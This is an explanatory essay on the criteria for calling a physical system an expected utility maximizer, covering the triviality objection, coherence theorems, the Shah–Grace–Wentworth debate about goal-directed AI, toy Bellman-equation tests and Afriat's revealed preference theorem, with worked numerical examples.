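# Nontrivial criteria for calling a physical system an expected utility maximizer

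## What it means to maximize expected utility

In decision theory, an expected utility maximizer is a system whose choices have the highest probability-weighted average utility, given some utility function and some beliefs. Economists have long described consumers and investors this way, and researchers in biology, cognitive science and artificial intelligence ask whether the description also fits organisms and machines. The triviality objection is that, for nearly any behaviour, an observer can write down a utility function which that behaviour maximizes, so merely calling a system an expected utility maximizer seems to rule nothing out. Those who want to keep the description have responded with criteria that some systems meet and others fail.

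### One choice under uncertainty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains expected utility with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The numbers in the cells are utilities.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

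A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The set of outcomes is called the outcome space, and here it has three members. The walker's belief is a probability distribution over what the walker does not know, which here is the weather. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability given that act. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a maximizer with this belief and these utilities takes the umbrella.

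The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose the utilities are 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The ranking of outcomes has not changed, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The choice changes because being dry but encumbered was halfway up from the worst outcome to the best, and is now only a third of the way up. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number or adding a constant to all of them, which decision theorists call a positive linear transformation, preserves this relative spacing and so never changes which option has the highest expected utility.

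Most contemporary decision theorists treat utility only as a measure of preference, so it need not be pleasure, money or self-interest. The modeller also chooses the outcome space. They could treat "wet, with a good umbrella sitting at home" as a separate outcome, or assign utilities to entire minute-by-minute histories of the walk. For other systems, the natural outcomes might be final states or amounts of food. Much of the dispute over triviality depends on how much freedom the modeller has in choosing outcomes.

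### From a choice to a policy

Suppose the walker also owns a barometer, which falls before 80 per cent of rainy days and 30 per cent of dry ones. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, raises the chance of rain from 0.6 to 0.8 if the barometer falls and lowers the chance to 0.3 if the barometer rises. With the first set of utilities, leaving the umbrella is better only if rain is less likely than not, so the best plan is to take the umbrella when the barometer falls and leave it otherwise. This plan has an expected utility of 5.8, compared with 5 for always taking the umbrella and 4 for never taking it.

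The plan is a small example of a policy, a rule that specifies a system's output, or the probability of each output, after every possible history of inputs and outputs. These include histories that never occur, so watching the walker for a week reveals only a small part of the policy.

Two standard models extend this picture to long sequences of choices. At each step of a Markov decision process (MDP), the system sees the state of the world and acts, and the next state depends on the current state, the act and chance. Each step brings a numerical reward, and utility is usually the sum of the rewards, often with later ones counting for less. Backgammon fits the model well, since both players see the whole board and only the dice are uncertain. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the system sees only a clue to the state, as a poker player sees some of the cards and the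 walker sees a barometer. The system then needs to form a belief about the hidden state and revise that belief after each observation.

In the POMDP described by Levine (2026) in *Math for AI Safety*, the agent has a world-model that specifies how likely each observation is in each state and how actions change the state. Given a policy, the model assigns a probability to every complete trajectory of states, observations and actions, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility over those trajectories. The actual world may differ from the model. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The drone could maximize expected utility perfectly relative to its beliefs and still set a pizza down in traffic, so failure in the real world is weak evidence against maximization.

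### Finding a system in the physical world

Unlike a walker, a lump of matter has no obvious list of options, so somebody has to decide what counts as its inputs and outputs. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, do this about as simply as possible. Their system has a finite set of sensor values, a finite set of actions and discrete time steps, and its actions can't depend on future inputs. They also assume that the theorist knows the system's policy, or at least has a model of it. This is a generous assumption, because the theorist then has the system's response to any sequence of inputs over any number of trials.

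A policy does not describe what happens inside a system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, include this by modelling the system as a stochastic Moore machine. Each input moves the machine to a new internal state, possibly with some randomness, and the current state alone determines the output. Biehl and Virgo concede that this is far from the most general kind of physical system, though it covers the digital computers that control most artificial agents. Machines with very different internal states can share the same policy, which matters when people disagree about what "maximizes" means.

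All of this first requires drawing a boundary around the system, and there is usually more than one sensible place to draw it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, borrow an example from Niels Bohr, in which a stick held by a person counts as part of the person for some activities and part of the surroundings for others. In their machine learning example, an engineer can draw the boundary of a learning algorithm around a whole neural network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers, which makes the earlier layers part of the environment. They cite Nan Jiang's result that even the optimal policy can change with the boundary.

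Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system has agency depends on a frame, which includes the boundary drawn around the system. They leave open which frames are defensible. For claims about expected utility, this dependence on the boundary seems tolerable, because two observers who draw different boundaries are asking about two different policies, and each question can still have a definite answer. It would be a problem if an observer could change the boundary after seeing the verdict.

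### What the representation theorems assume

The usual argument that rational agents maximize expected utility relies on representation theorems. According to these theorems, if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function for which ranking options by expected utility matches those preferences.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best known of these theorems in 1944. They took as given an agent's preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield each outcome with a stated probability. They imposed four axioms:

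- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

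Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function on outcomes whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. That function is unique up to positive linear transformation. Continuity makes it possible to measure utilities. A walker who is indifferent between being dry but encumbered and a fifty-fifty gamble on the best and worst outcomes has the first set of umbrella utilities. A walker who is indifferent when the gamble gives only a one-in-three chance of the best outcome has the second set.

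These axioms rule out some common preferences, as an example from the economist Maurice Allais shows. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. If u is utility, the first preference requires 0.34 u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0). The second requires the reverse, so no utility function on sums of money is consistent with both.

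That result holds only if the outcomes are just sums of money. If "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" counts as a different outcome from plain "nothing", the conflict disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) raises the worry that a modeller could explain away any apparent violation by redescribing the options in this way. The theory would then be "effectively vacuous" as a standard of rationality. One reply is to restrict which differences can make two outcomes distinct.

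Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 needs no stated probabilities. Savage took as given a preference ordering over acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. From six axioms Savage derived both a unique probability function, which plausibly represents the agent's beliefs, and a utility function unique up to positive linear transformation. The idea behind the derivation is that bets reveal beliefs: someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than the same prize on tails thinks heads more likely. The price is a very large menu. The agent must have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that brings a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains, which nobody could perform. (Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, a relative of these results, starts from undominated decision rules instead.)

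Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage started from preferences, but anyone studying a physical system has only its behaviour. McGregor and colleagues stress this difference between their results and the classical theorems. Inferring preferences from choices requires already knowing the chooser's beliefs, and inferring beliefs requires already knowing the preferences. Suppose the walker, with no barometer to consult, leaves the umbrella at home. The walker may have the first set of utilities and think rain less likely than not, or may have the second set, on which leaving the umbrella is better as long as the chance of rain is below two thirds. Behaviour therefore doesn't give the near-uniqueness of the classical theorems, and McGregor and colleagues note that the belief-and-goal descriptions fitting a single policy can be "of very different character". Levine also says that, without further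 assumptions, behaviour alone cannot reveal both an agent's model of the world and its goal, even in principle.

Some economists hold the revealed preference view, which defines a preference as a pattern of choice. Completeness then follows automatically, because the chooser always ends up choosing something. But the other axioms concern choices among lotteries or acts, which are far easier to offer to a person than to a thermostat. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices. On that view, part of the dispute is whether a bacterium has any preferences to which the theorems could apply.

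### Two readings of the claim

Imagine a second walker who has never heard of probability and follows a grandparent's rule to take an umbrella when the barometer falls and leave it at home when the barometer rises. The first walker calculates expected utilities each morning and arrives at the same policy. Whether both maximize expected utility depends on which of two claims we mean.

The weaker claim, an as-if attribution, is that the system behaves as though it had certain beliefs and goals, whatever happens inside it. This is true of both walkers. The stronger claim is that the system contains something that computes expected utilities and compares them, which is true only of the first walker. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes a similar disagreement about how to interpret the theory. Philosophers typically regard utilities and degrees of belief as psychologically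 real, while economists typically regard them as mere representations of preferences. Okasha prefers the psychological reading for describing agents but holds that normative uses of the theory need the representational one.

The representation theorems are not enough to derive the stronger claim from the weaker. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, several critics have pointed out that being representable by a probability function and a utility function is different from having them. The same preferences can also be described as those of an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability and who does not maximize expected utility. Something other than the preferences has to favour one description over the other.

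Neither reading is satisfactory. The stronger one excludes rocks, which compute nothing, but it may also exclude most people most of the time, and it needs an account of what it takes for a physical process to compute an expected utility. Biehl and Virgo take a middle position, requiring only that a system's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs and that its outputs are optimal given those beliefs. The weaker, as-if reading suits systems whose internal workings nobody understands, but the triviality objection applies directly to it, because McGregor and colleagues prove that every policy in their framework is optimal for some combination of beliefs and goal. The as-if claim therefore needs a further condition that some systems fail to meet. Thermostats, swimming bacteria and neural networks are useful test cases because people disagree about whether it makes sense to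 attribute goals to any of them.

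## Why any behaviour fits some utility function

A third walker has the same barometer but reads it the wrong way round, taking the umbrella when the barometer rises and leaving it at home when the barometer falls. With the first set of umbrella utilities and correct beliefs about barometers, this plan has an expected utility of 3.2, compared with 5.8 for the sensible one. An observer can still call the walker a maximizer by changing either the beliefs or the utilities attributed to the walker. If the walker believes that the barometer rises before 80 per cent of rainy days and 30 per cent of dry ones, the backward plan is the best available and has an expected utility of 5.8. Alternatively, the observer can assign a utility of 1 to taking the umbrella after a rise and to leaving it after a fall, and 0 to the other two combinations, so that the walker gets a utility of 1 every day, whatever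 the weather.

### Writing the behaviour into the utility function

Changing the utilities in this way works for any deterministic policy, meaning one that always gives the same action after the same history of observations and actions. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) took an agent with such a policy and assigned a complete history a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one the agent would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. The agent is certain to get 1, so no other policy can do better. Dewey was looking for a pattern of behaviour that all utility maximizers share, and concluded that there isn't one, because every agent is a utility maximizer of this kind.

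Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* defines the utility function one step at a time. Let h be the history so far and a the next action. Then U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy for ten steps gives a total utility of 10, while departing from it at two of those steps gives 8.

The step-by-step version also has to assume that a system can't gain extra steps by departing from its policy. For example, a machine's policy might be to switch itself off at the third step and, if it is somehow still running after that, to blink a light. Following the policy gives a utility of 3. Staying on at the third step and then blinking through the tenth gives 9, so the policy isn't optimal. Dewey's all-or-nothing utility avoids this problem because one wrong action makes the total 0, whatever happens later.

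Even a rock's behaviour fits some utility function. A rock lies still whatever happens around it, so an observer can describe it as preferring to lie still and always satisfying that preference. Shah responds to the objection that a rock doesn't choose anything by saying that it is then unclear how to define what it means for an AI system to choose without the definition also covering thermostats and rocks.

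The simplest construction assigns every outcome the same utility. Every option then has the same expected utility in every situation, so every policy is optimal, including one that chooses at random. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, notes that a creature that does nothing but twitch on the ground may be indifferent between all outcomes, or may want the universe to unfold exactly as it is unfolding, including its twitches.

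### Demanding a unique optimum

A utility function that makes every policy optimal gives no reason to expect one behaviour over another. It seems reasonable to require beliefs and a goal for which the system's policy is the only optimal one. Anyone who knew them could then work out what the system would do.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that this stricter demand excludes very little. In their framework, an observer interprets the system as believing it is in a particular environment and trying to maximize the probability that a success signal occurs at least once. The signal may occur at any step, but the system never sees it. They prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some environment and goal if and only if it is deterministic.

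They prove the first half by building an environment that tests the system. At each step the environment sends a random sensor value and produces success with probability 3/4, as long as the system has followed the policy exactly at every earlier step. After one deviation, success can no longer occur. A system that always follows the policy has a (1/4)ⁿ chance of no success in n steps, which shrinks towards zero, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. A system that deviates at the first step still gets that step's chance, because its action and the signal are simultaneous, so it succeeds with probability 3/4. One that first deviates at the third step has a 1 in 64 chance of never succeeding. Any departure from the policy, however late or unlikely, lowers the probability of success.

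The random sensor values in this environment give every possible sequence of inputs some chance of occurring, so the test covers the whole policy. The figure of 3/4 is arbitrary, but it has to be less than 1, because if the system were certain it had already succeeded, any later action would be optimal.

The second half depends on the fact that an average cannot be higher than every value that goes into it. A walker without a barometer who tosses a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.5, midway between 5 for always taking it and 4 for never taking it. Any random policy is similarly a mixture of other policies, and its expected utility is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them does as well or better. A random policy can therefore be optimal, as it is when utility is constant, but only if another policy is equally good.

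This argument assumes that the other policies are available. McGregor and colleagues give an example where they aren't, adapted from a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. The driver is on a motorway with endless identical exits, wants to turn off at the second, and has no memory. Always turning fails because the driver takes the first exit, and never turning fails because the driver misses the second. If the driver turns with probability p at each exit, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half, so tossing a coin at each exit is uniquely optimal among policies that need no memory.

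With no such restriction, the uniqueness test only separates deterministic systems from random ones, so a clockwork toy passes while an animal whose movements are slightly random fails. Hardly anyone who asks whether a system has goals wants to draw the line there. McGregor and colleagues describe the result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for the idea that an observer could detect agents by some special feature of their behaviour.

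They don't think the testing environment explains anything well. Using it means attributing to a system the belief that it must act exactly as it does or lose all hope of success, and they suspect this will rarely, if ever, be a fruitful way to explain a real agent. The same policy may also be uniquely optimal for a much more natural environment and goal. They list as a limitation that their framework provides no way to rank the natural attribution above the silly one.

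### The freedoms behind the constructions

The constructions work because the observer can choose several things after seeing the behaviour, including what the utility is about. Dewey and Shah both include the system's own actions in the outcomes, so no pattern of choice looks like a mistake. Economists and philosophers often illustrate irrationality with a money pump, a series of trades that brings someone back to where they started with less money. But Grace points out that a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home may simply have wanted to visit Paris. The forum post *What do people mean when they say that something will become more...* makes the general point that an observer can always redescribe losing resources as spending them to satisfy a preference.

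An observer can give up this freedom by fixing the outcome space in advance. Tests of counterfactual robustness, which measure whether a system still reaches the same outcome when its actions have different effects, also limit it, because a system that values only its own movements has no reason to change them when they no longer produce that outcome.

The observer also decides what the system believes. Crediting the third walker with beliefs about a backward barometer made its behaviour fit a utility function, and the environment in which McGregor and colleagues test a system need not resemble any the system has been in. They contrast this with inverse reinforcement learning, a family of machine learning methods that infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour and generally take the environment as given. Another way to restrict the observer's choice is to look inside the system for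 states that can serve as its beliefs, and to require that they change sensibly as new inputs arrive.

Shah's function is also at least as complex as the policy, since it contains a complete copy of it, so anyone who can write the function down already knows everything it could predict. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot with a program to find things that look blue and shoot them with a laser. One could try to save the idea that the robot minimizes blueness by adding qualifications about its visual system and an exception for holograms, but the essay compares this to "overfitting a curve". According to *bridging expected utility maximization and optimization*, expected utility theory predicts next to nothing until one combines it with some notion of complexity. Compression criteria do this by testing whether the goal is shorter to state than the mechanism. Criteria based on Dennett's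 intentional stance test whether treating the system as an agent improves predictions. The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* applies a similar standard to a pocket calculator. One can regard the calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after the keys for two plus two, but this hardly helps anyone understand it.

Some also object to using simplicity as a criterion. *What do people mean* compares someone who maximizes the value of their coins with someone who maximizes the coins' total size, and argues that it is irrelevant which goal is simpler. This seems a sound objection to ranking maximizers by the simplicity of their goals. It has less force against comparing the simplicity of a goal with that of the mechanism that produces the same behaviour, since both coin collectors could pass that test.

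The observer's last free choice is which alternatives to count. If a rock can only lie still, its one possible policy is optimal for every utility function. If the alternatives include rolling uphill, the observer has to explain why the rock doesn't do so. The choice matters for people too, because in the absent-minded driver problem, tossing a coin is the unique best policy only if the comparison leaves out drivers with a memory. Testing for Pareto optimality makes this choice explicit, because one has to list the available alternatives and check whether any of them does better in one respect without doing worse in another.

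Restricting utility functions in one way usually leaves enough freedom to fit any behaviour. Suppose we forbid preferences that vary with the time of day, such as wanting a red apple at odd hours and a green one at even hours. *What do people mean* notes that this does not rule out describing a chess program with a utility function that lists the move it prefers in each position. If each program is judged by its own list, Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, is as good a maximizer as Stockfish, a modern program that would easily beat it.

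### An older complaint in economics and philosophy

Economists argued about this long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1981 Lawrence Boland argued that the hypothesis that every decision-maker maximizes something is untestable because of its logical form. Researchers who fail to find what someone maximizes haven't refuted the hypothesis, because they may not have looked in the right place. They can't verify it either, because no number of successes would cover every decision-maker. Boland was responding to critics of mainstream economics, who he thought were wasting their time trying to prove the hypothesis false.

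Philosophers raised a related problem about individual people. Adrian Piper's *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* discusses a man named Sylvester, who has to rank three ends: being a dentist, being a poet and making a lot of money. Sylvester decides that being a rich dentist would make him happier than being a poet. He then finds himself writing poems, attending readings and publishing a little magazine while his dental practice suffers, which deeply troubles him.

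Piper argues that two possible defences of utility maximization would make the requirement to maximize vacuous. A defender could insist that Sylvester's priorities must have changed, since he is now pursuing poetry, but then any action a person takes will reorganize their priorities to fit. The defender could instead deny that Sylvester is really acting when he writes poems. Piper thinks this is plainly false, and that it would also mean nothing that violated the requirement could count as an action.

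Sylvester is a harder case than the rock because he has an opinion about what he wants. If we define his utility by that opinion, his behaviour fails to maximize it, so the claim that he is a maximizer is false rather than trivial. The triviality objection returns only if we infer his utility from his behaviour even when he disagrees. A bacterium has no opinion about what it wants, so we need another way to determine which goal to attribute to it.

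### Shah's argument and Grace's reply

Shah used the construction to attack an argument about advanced AI. It starts from coherence theorems (the usual but disputed name for results that connect consistent or undominated choice with expected utility maximization). According to the argument, an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility follows a dominated strategy. Humans shouldn't expect to notice such a failure in an agent much smarter than they are, because the agent could notice it too. So a superintelligent agent will look to humans like an expected utility maximizer, and such maximizers are dangerous.

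Shah accepts that a superintelligent agent will look like a maximizer but denies that we can infer anything about danger from this. Shah attributes the familiar dangers to goal-directed behaviour, a term left to intuition, or to explicitly maximizing a reward. A robot that constantly twitches maximizes some utility function, and so does an agent that always picks the option labelled "A". Nobody can exploit either, and neither has any reason to seize resources. Shah also argues that a slightly wrong utility function need not be catastrophic. If a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and its only error is assigning 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs a toe, the error can do no more harm than that.

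Shah distinguishes two claims: that we can infer an agent has goals from its intelligence alone, and that humans are likely to build agents with goals. The construction counts only against the first claim. Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but this is a fact about people that no theorem about rational choice establishes. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but maintains that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

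Katja Grace, who wrote the reply for the research group AI Impacts, also doesn't dispute the construction, but objects that Shah's argument is about logical implication when what matters is probability. Coherence can make some behaviours more likely than others without ruling any out. And a system isn't coherent just because an outsider can rationalize its behaviour, since coherence also depends on what the system actually prefers and believes.

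Grace gives the example of an assistant program that buys a gym membership for its user. It offers $5 a week for a basic membership, agrees to pay $7 for one with morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it actually prefers better memberships and prefers its user to have more money, and weighs the two inconsistently from one comparison to the next, then it has a reason to change by its own standards.

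Two systems can also behave identically while differing internally. Grace describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once its occupants settle their argument.

Pressure towards coherence could come from the agent itself, from whoever designs or selects it, or from competition with more coherent agents. Grace guesses that this pressure generally makes agents more goal-directed, because incoherent agents waste effort working against themselves. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure like twelve rather than end up wanting to ride a dolphin, even though that would be equally coherent. Grace admits that the strength of this pressure is unknown.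 Humans still make the inconsistent choices in Allais's example, and something with no preferences may be under no such pressure.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought this reply still didn't explain what it means for a real agent to maximize expected utility. Grace relies on a system's actual preferences but doesn't say which physical features count as preferences. In a footnote, Grace suggests that they might be whatever tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo thought this was another definition in terms of behaviour, so Shah's original objection still applied. He compared expected utility to a character's health points in a computer game. People have something like health points, and one can prove theorems about them, but trying to maximize them would teach a surgeon nothing about how to build an artificial liver.

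Ngo is right that the preferences are missing, and the gym example depends entirely on them. Still, the footnote requires a tendency to favour an outcome across a range of circumstances, which is more than Shah's construction requires. A twitching robot could lack that tendency, unless the outcome is the twitching itself.

Shah and Grace found in their exchange that they had been discussing different steps. Grace was interested in how an agent with weak or conflicting goals might come to pursue goals more strongly. Shah agreed that coherence arguments make sense there, but still doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all.

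### Wentworth's objection to the slogan

Shah presents the construction under the heading "all behavior can be rationalized as EU maximization", which John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, called misleading. On his account, a coherence theorem starts from some notion of resources and outcomes and derives a corresponding notion of expected utility maximization, and every system counts as a maximizer only if the notion of resources is trivial. The bacterium *E. coli* has limited energy and needs to find food, so Wentworth expected a theorem about food and energy to have real implications for how it swims. Those implications could be false, and he thought biologists would learn something if they were.

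Shah largely agreed. The scarce resources for a particular organism or machine are often obvious, and Shah accepted that the theorems then have content. The post criticized an argument that assumed only that a system was intelligent. Shah conceded that the slogan is misleading on its own, but saw no way to make the point without something like it. Wentworth accepted this but thought many readers had come away believing that coherence arguments are much harder to apply to real systems than they are.

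The two also agreed that the objection loses force once we know how a system would behave in circumstances that never arise. McGregor and colleagues' theorem suggests that the objection keeps more force than this, since every deterministic policy fits some goal even when we know the complete policy. Wentworth's point about resources is stronger. If we decide before watching a bacterium swim that energy and food are what matter, we can no longer explain a wasteful route by saying that the bacterium wanted to take it.

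## Fixing in advance what the utility is about

In a simple example, a machine holds a cookie, a carrot or a pizza. It gets one move, in which it can keep the item or exchange it for either of the others, and then an observer looks at what it holds. Before the move, the observer announces that the machine's utility may depend only on the final item. The observer can still choose any three numbers as the utilities of the three foods, even after seeing what the machine does, but some machines can now fail to qualify as expected utility maximizers.

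One machine exchanges a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. When it started with the cookie, it could have ended with any of the three foods, and it ended with the carrot. If it is a maximizer, the carrot must therefore have at least as much utility as the other two. The same reasoning applies to the pizza and the cookie, so all three must have equal utility. Every policy is optimal under that utility function, so the observer learns nothing from the fact that it fits.

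### Counting the policies

A deterministic policy for this machine specifies a final food for each of the three starting items, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies. A policy is optimal for a utility function if every food it ends with has the highest utility, ties included, so the verdict depends on how many different foods the policy ends with.

| Different foods the policy ends with | Policies | Optimal for some non-constant utility | Optimal if no two foods may tie | Optimal if each move may earn its own reward |
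|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two | 18 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Three | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 27 | 21 | 3 | 27 |

The 18 policies in the middle row pass only if the two foods they end with are tied for best. The six policies that fail are the cycle above, the same cycle in reverse, the three policies that swap two foods and keep the third, and the policy of keeping whatever one has. A rock behaves this last way, so it fails the test if the observer thinks it could have ended up elsewhere.

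In the last column, utility may also depend on the move itself. Shah's construction then works again, so all 27 policies are optimal.

Whether to allow ties matters more as the number of states grows. With ten foods instead of three, fewer than one policy in 2,700 fails if ties are allowed, and only one in a billion passes if they aren't. Neither rule seems to give a useful criterion, because allowing ties excludes almost nothing and forbidding them excludes even a machine that likes carrots and pizzas equally and takes whichever is closer. If ties are allowed, the observer also needs to see a lot of the policy. Watching the three-food machine from only two of its starting points can never show that it fails, because at least one food remains unchosen and could be worse than the others.

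### Working backwards from the end

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) extends this reasoning to any number of states and moves. It uses a deterministic MDP, in which the current state and action determine the next state. Utility depends only on the state at a final time T.

Suppose a policy is optimal for some utility function of this kind. We can then work out what each earlier state is worth by starting at the end. At time T, the value of a state is its utility. At any earlier time t, it is the best value the system can reach in one step:

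V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1), taken over all states s′ reachable from s.

A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a reachable state with the highest value.

Suppose the system can move to either A or B from each of two states, and the policy moves to A from one and to B from the other. For the policy to be optimal, A must be worth at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, so the two have equal value. Since the value of each is the utility of the final state that the policy reaches from it, those two final states have equal utility. These equalities are transitive, so if they link all the final states, the policy is optimal only for a constant utility.

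The converse holds too. If the equalities leave the final states in two or more separate groups, we can rank the groups so that the policy never picks a lower one when a higher one is available. This is possible because the groups can't form a cycle, since a cycle would have forced their utilities to be equal and merged them. Numbering the groups from lowest to highest gives a non-constant utility function for which the policy is optimal.

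The proof doesn't require anyone to offer the system trades or try to take its money, which answers the complaint that nobody runs money pumps in real life. It also doesn't require perfect optimization. Wentworth and Lorell note that if a policy may fall short of the best by a small amount ε, an inconsistent choice implies only that two values are within ε of each other, not that they are equal. ε has to be measured relative to the utility gap between the best and worst final states, because otherwise an observer could shrink all the utilities until every policy was within ε of the best.

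### Checking values without knowing the goal

Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) approaches the same idea through caches, where programs store results they have already computed. Suppose a program stores the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before it. If 3, 5 and 11 appear in a row, we can tell there is an error without looking at the rest of the list. If every such local check succeeds and the first two numbers are right, the whole list is right.

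Wentworth then describes a game in which a player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and applies one of four operations to it on each of ten turns. The score depends only on the final number. A program can play well by storing the best score achievable from each number at each turn. The four operations turn 23 into 23, 25, 22 or 70, so the value stored for 23 at turn five should equal the largest of the values stored for those four numbers at turn six. This is a Bellman equation, the standard consistency condition in sequential choice, with no term for immediate payoff. The equation is the same however the final numbers are scored, so an observer can check whether a program's stored values satisfy it without knowing the program's goal.

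Wentworth concludes that a system whose values fail this check doesn't maximize any utility over final states. That is slightly too strong, because adding 1 to every value stored for turn six would break the equations without changing any move. The program only compares values for the same turn. A safer test, which Wentworth goes on to consider, is whether any set of values that passes the check would lead to the system's policy. The result depends on how the system must handle ties. If it must choose at random between equally good options, a deterministic system can't have any ties, which leaves three policies for the food machine. If it only has to avoid choosing a worse option over a better one, 21 are left.

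### Why the aim has to be distant

If immediate payoffs are allowed, any stored values can pass the check. Suppose the score is the final number, and the program has stored a value of 150 for the number 97 with one turn left. The best it can do is add 2 and finish with 99. An observer can explain the extra 51 points by supposing that the player earns them for holding 97 at that moment. In a reply to a reader, Wentworth shows that one can do this for every entry by working back from the last turn.

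Wentworth and Lorell compare this with electric fields. A suitable arrangement of charges can produce any field, but far fewer fields are possible in a region with no charges. Similarly, they think coherence constrains a policy only where the system acts for the sake of something far away. If a system fails their test but still maximizes something, short-range aims must dominate its behaviour.

A test about a distant final state leaves out many of the systems that people argue about. A bacterium feeds as it swims, and a thermostat responds to the current temperature, so failing the test would hardly show that either has no goal.

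Immediate payoffs can still rule out some policies. Suppose the food machine makes many moves and after each one earns the utility of the food it then holds, with the same three utilities throughout. Its current choice doesn't limit what it can have later, so it should always move to one of the foods with the highest utility. If it follows the same policy at every move, 21 of the 27 policies again qualify. The other six qualify only if the payoff can depend on which food the machine gave up. An observer who decides in advance that every unit of food counts equally, whenever the bacterium eats it, can therefore test a short-sighted system too.

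### How economists test shoppers

Economists have used a test of this sort since 1967, when Sydney Afriat proved a theorem about consumers. The outcomes are baskets of goods, and the data are the prices a shopper faced and what they bought. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain that economists rule out a constant utility function by assuming that every basket has another very close to it that the shopper would prefer. Given that assumption, two purchases can be enough to show that a shopper isn't maximizing any utility function.

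| | Price of a loaf | Price of a cheese | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 loaves, 4 cheeses | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 loaves, 2 cheeses | $10 | $8 |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the week 2 basket and had $2 left to improve on it. They didn't, so the week 1 basket must have higher utility. In week 2 they turned down the week 1 basket in the same way, so the week 2 basket must have higher utility, which is a contradiction.

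The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids such cycles of any length. It rules out any chain of purchases in which the shopper bought each basket when the next one cost no more, and bought the last when the first cost strictly less. Any maximizer who always wants more of something obeys the axiom, since otherwise a basket would have higher utility than itself. Afriat proved the surprising converse that whenever a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom, some utility function fits it, and this function can be chosen so that more of every good is always better.

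To find that function, one looks for a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each week t, such that for every pair of weeks

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s at week t's prices − amount spent in week t).

Substituting any basket for basket s in the right-hand side and taking the smallest value over all the weeks then gives that basket's utility. For the shopper above, the inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂, and no positive λs satisfy both.

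Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how inconsistent a shopper's choices are. It is calculated by shrinking the budgets used in the comparisons until the contradictions disappear. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. The shopper here scores 0.8, because the rejected basket cost 80 per cent of what the shopper spent.

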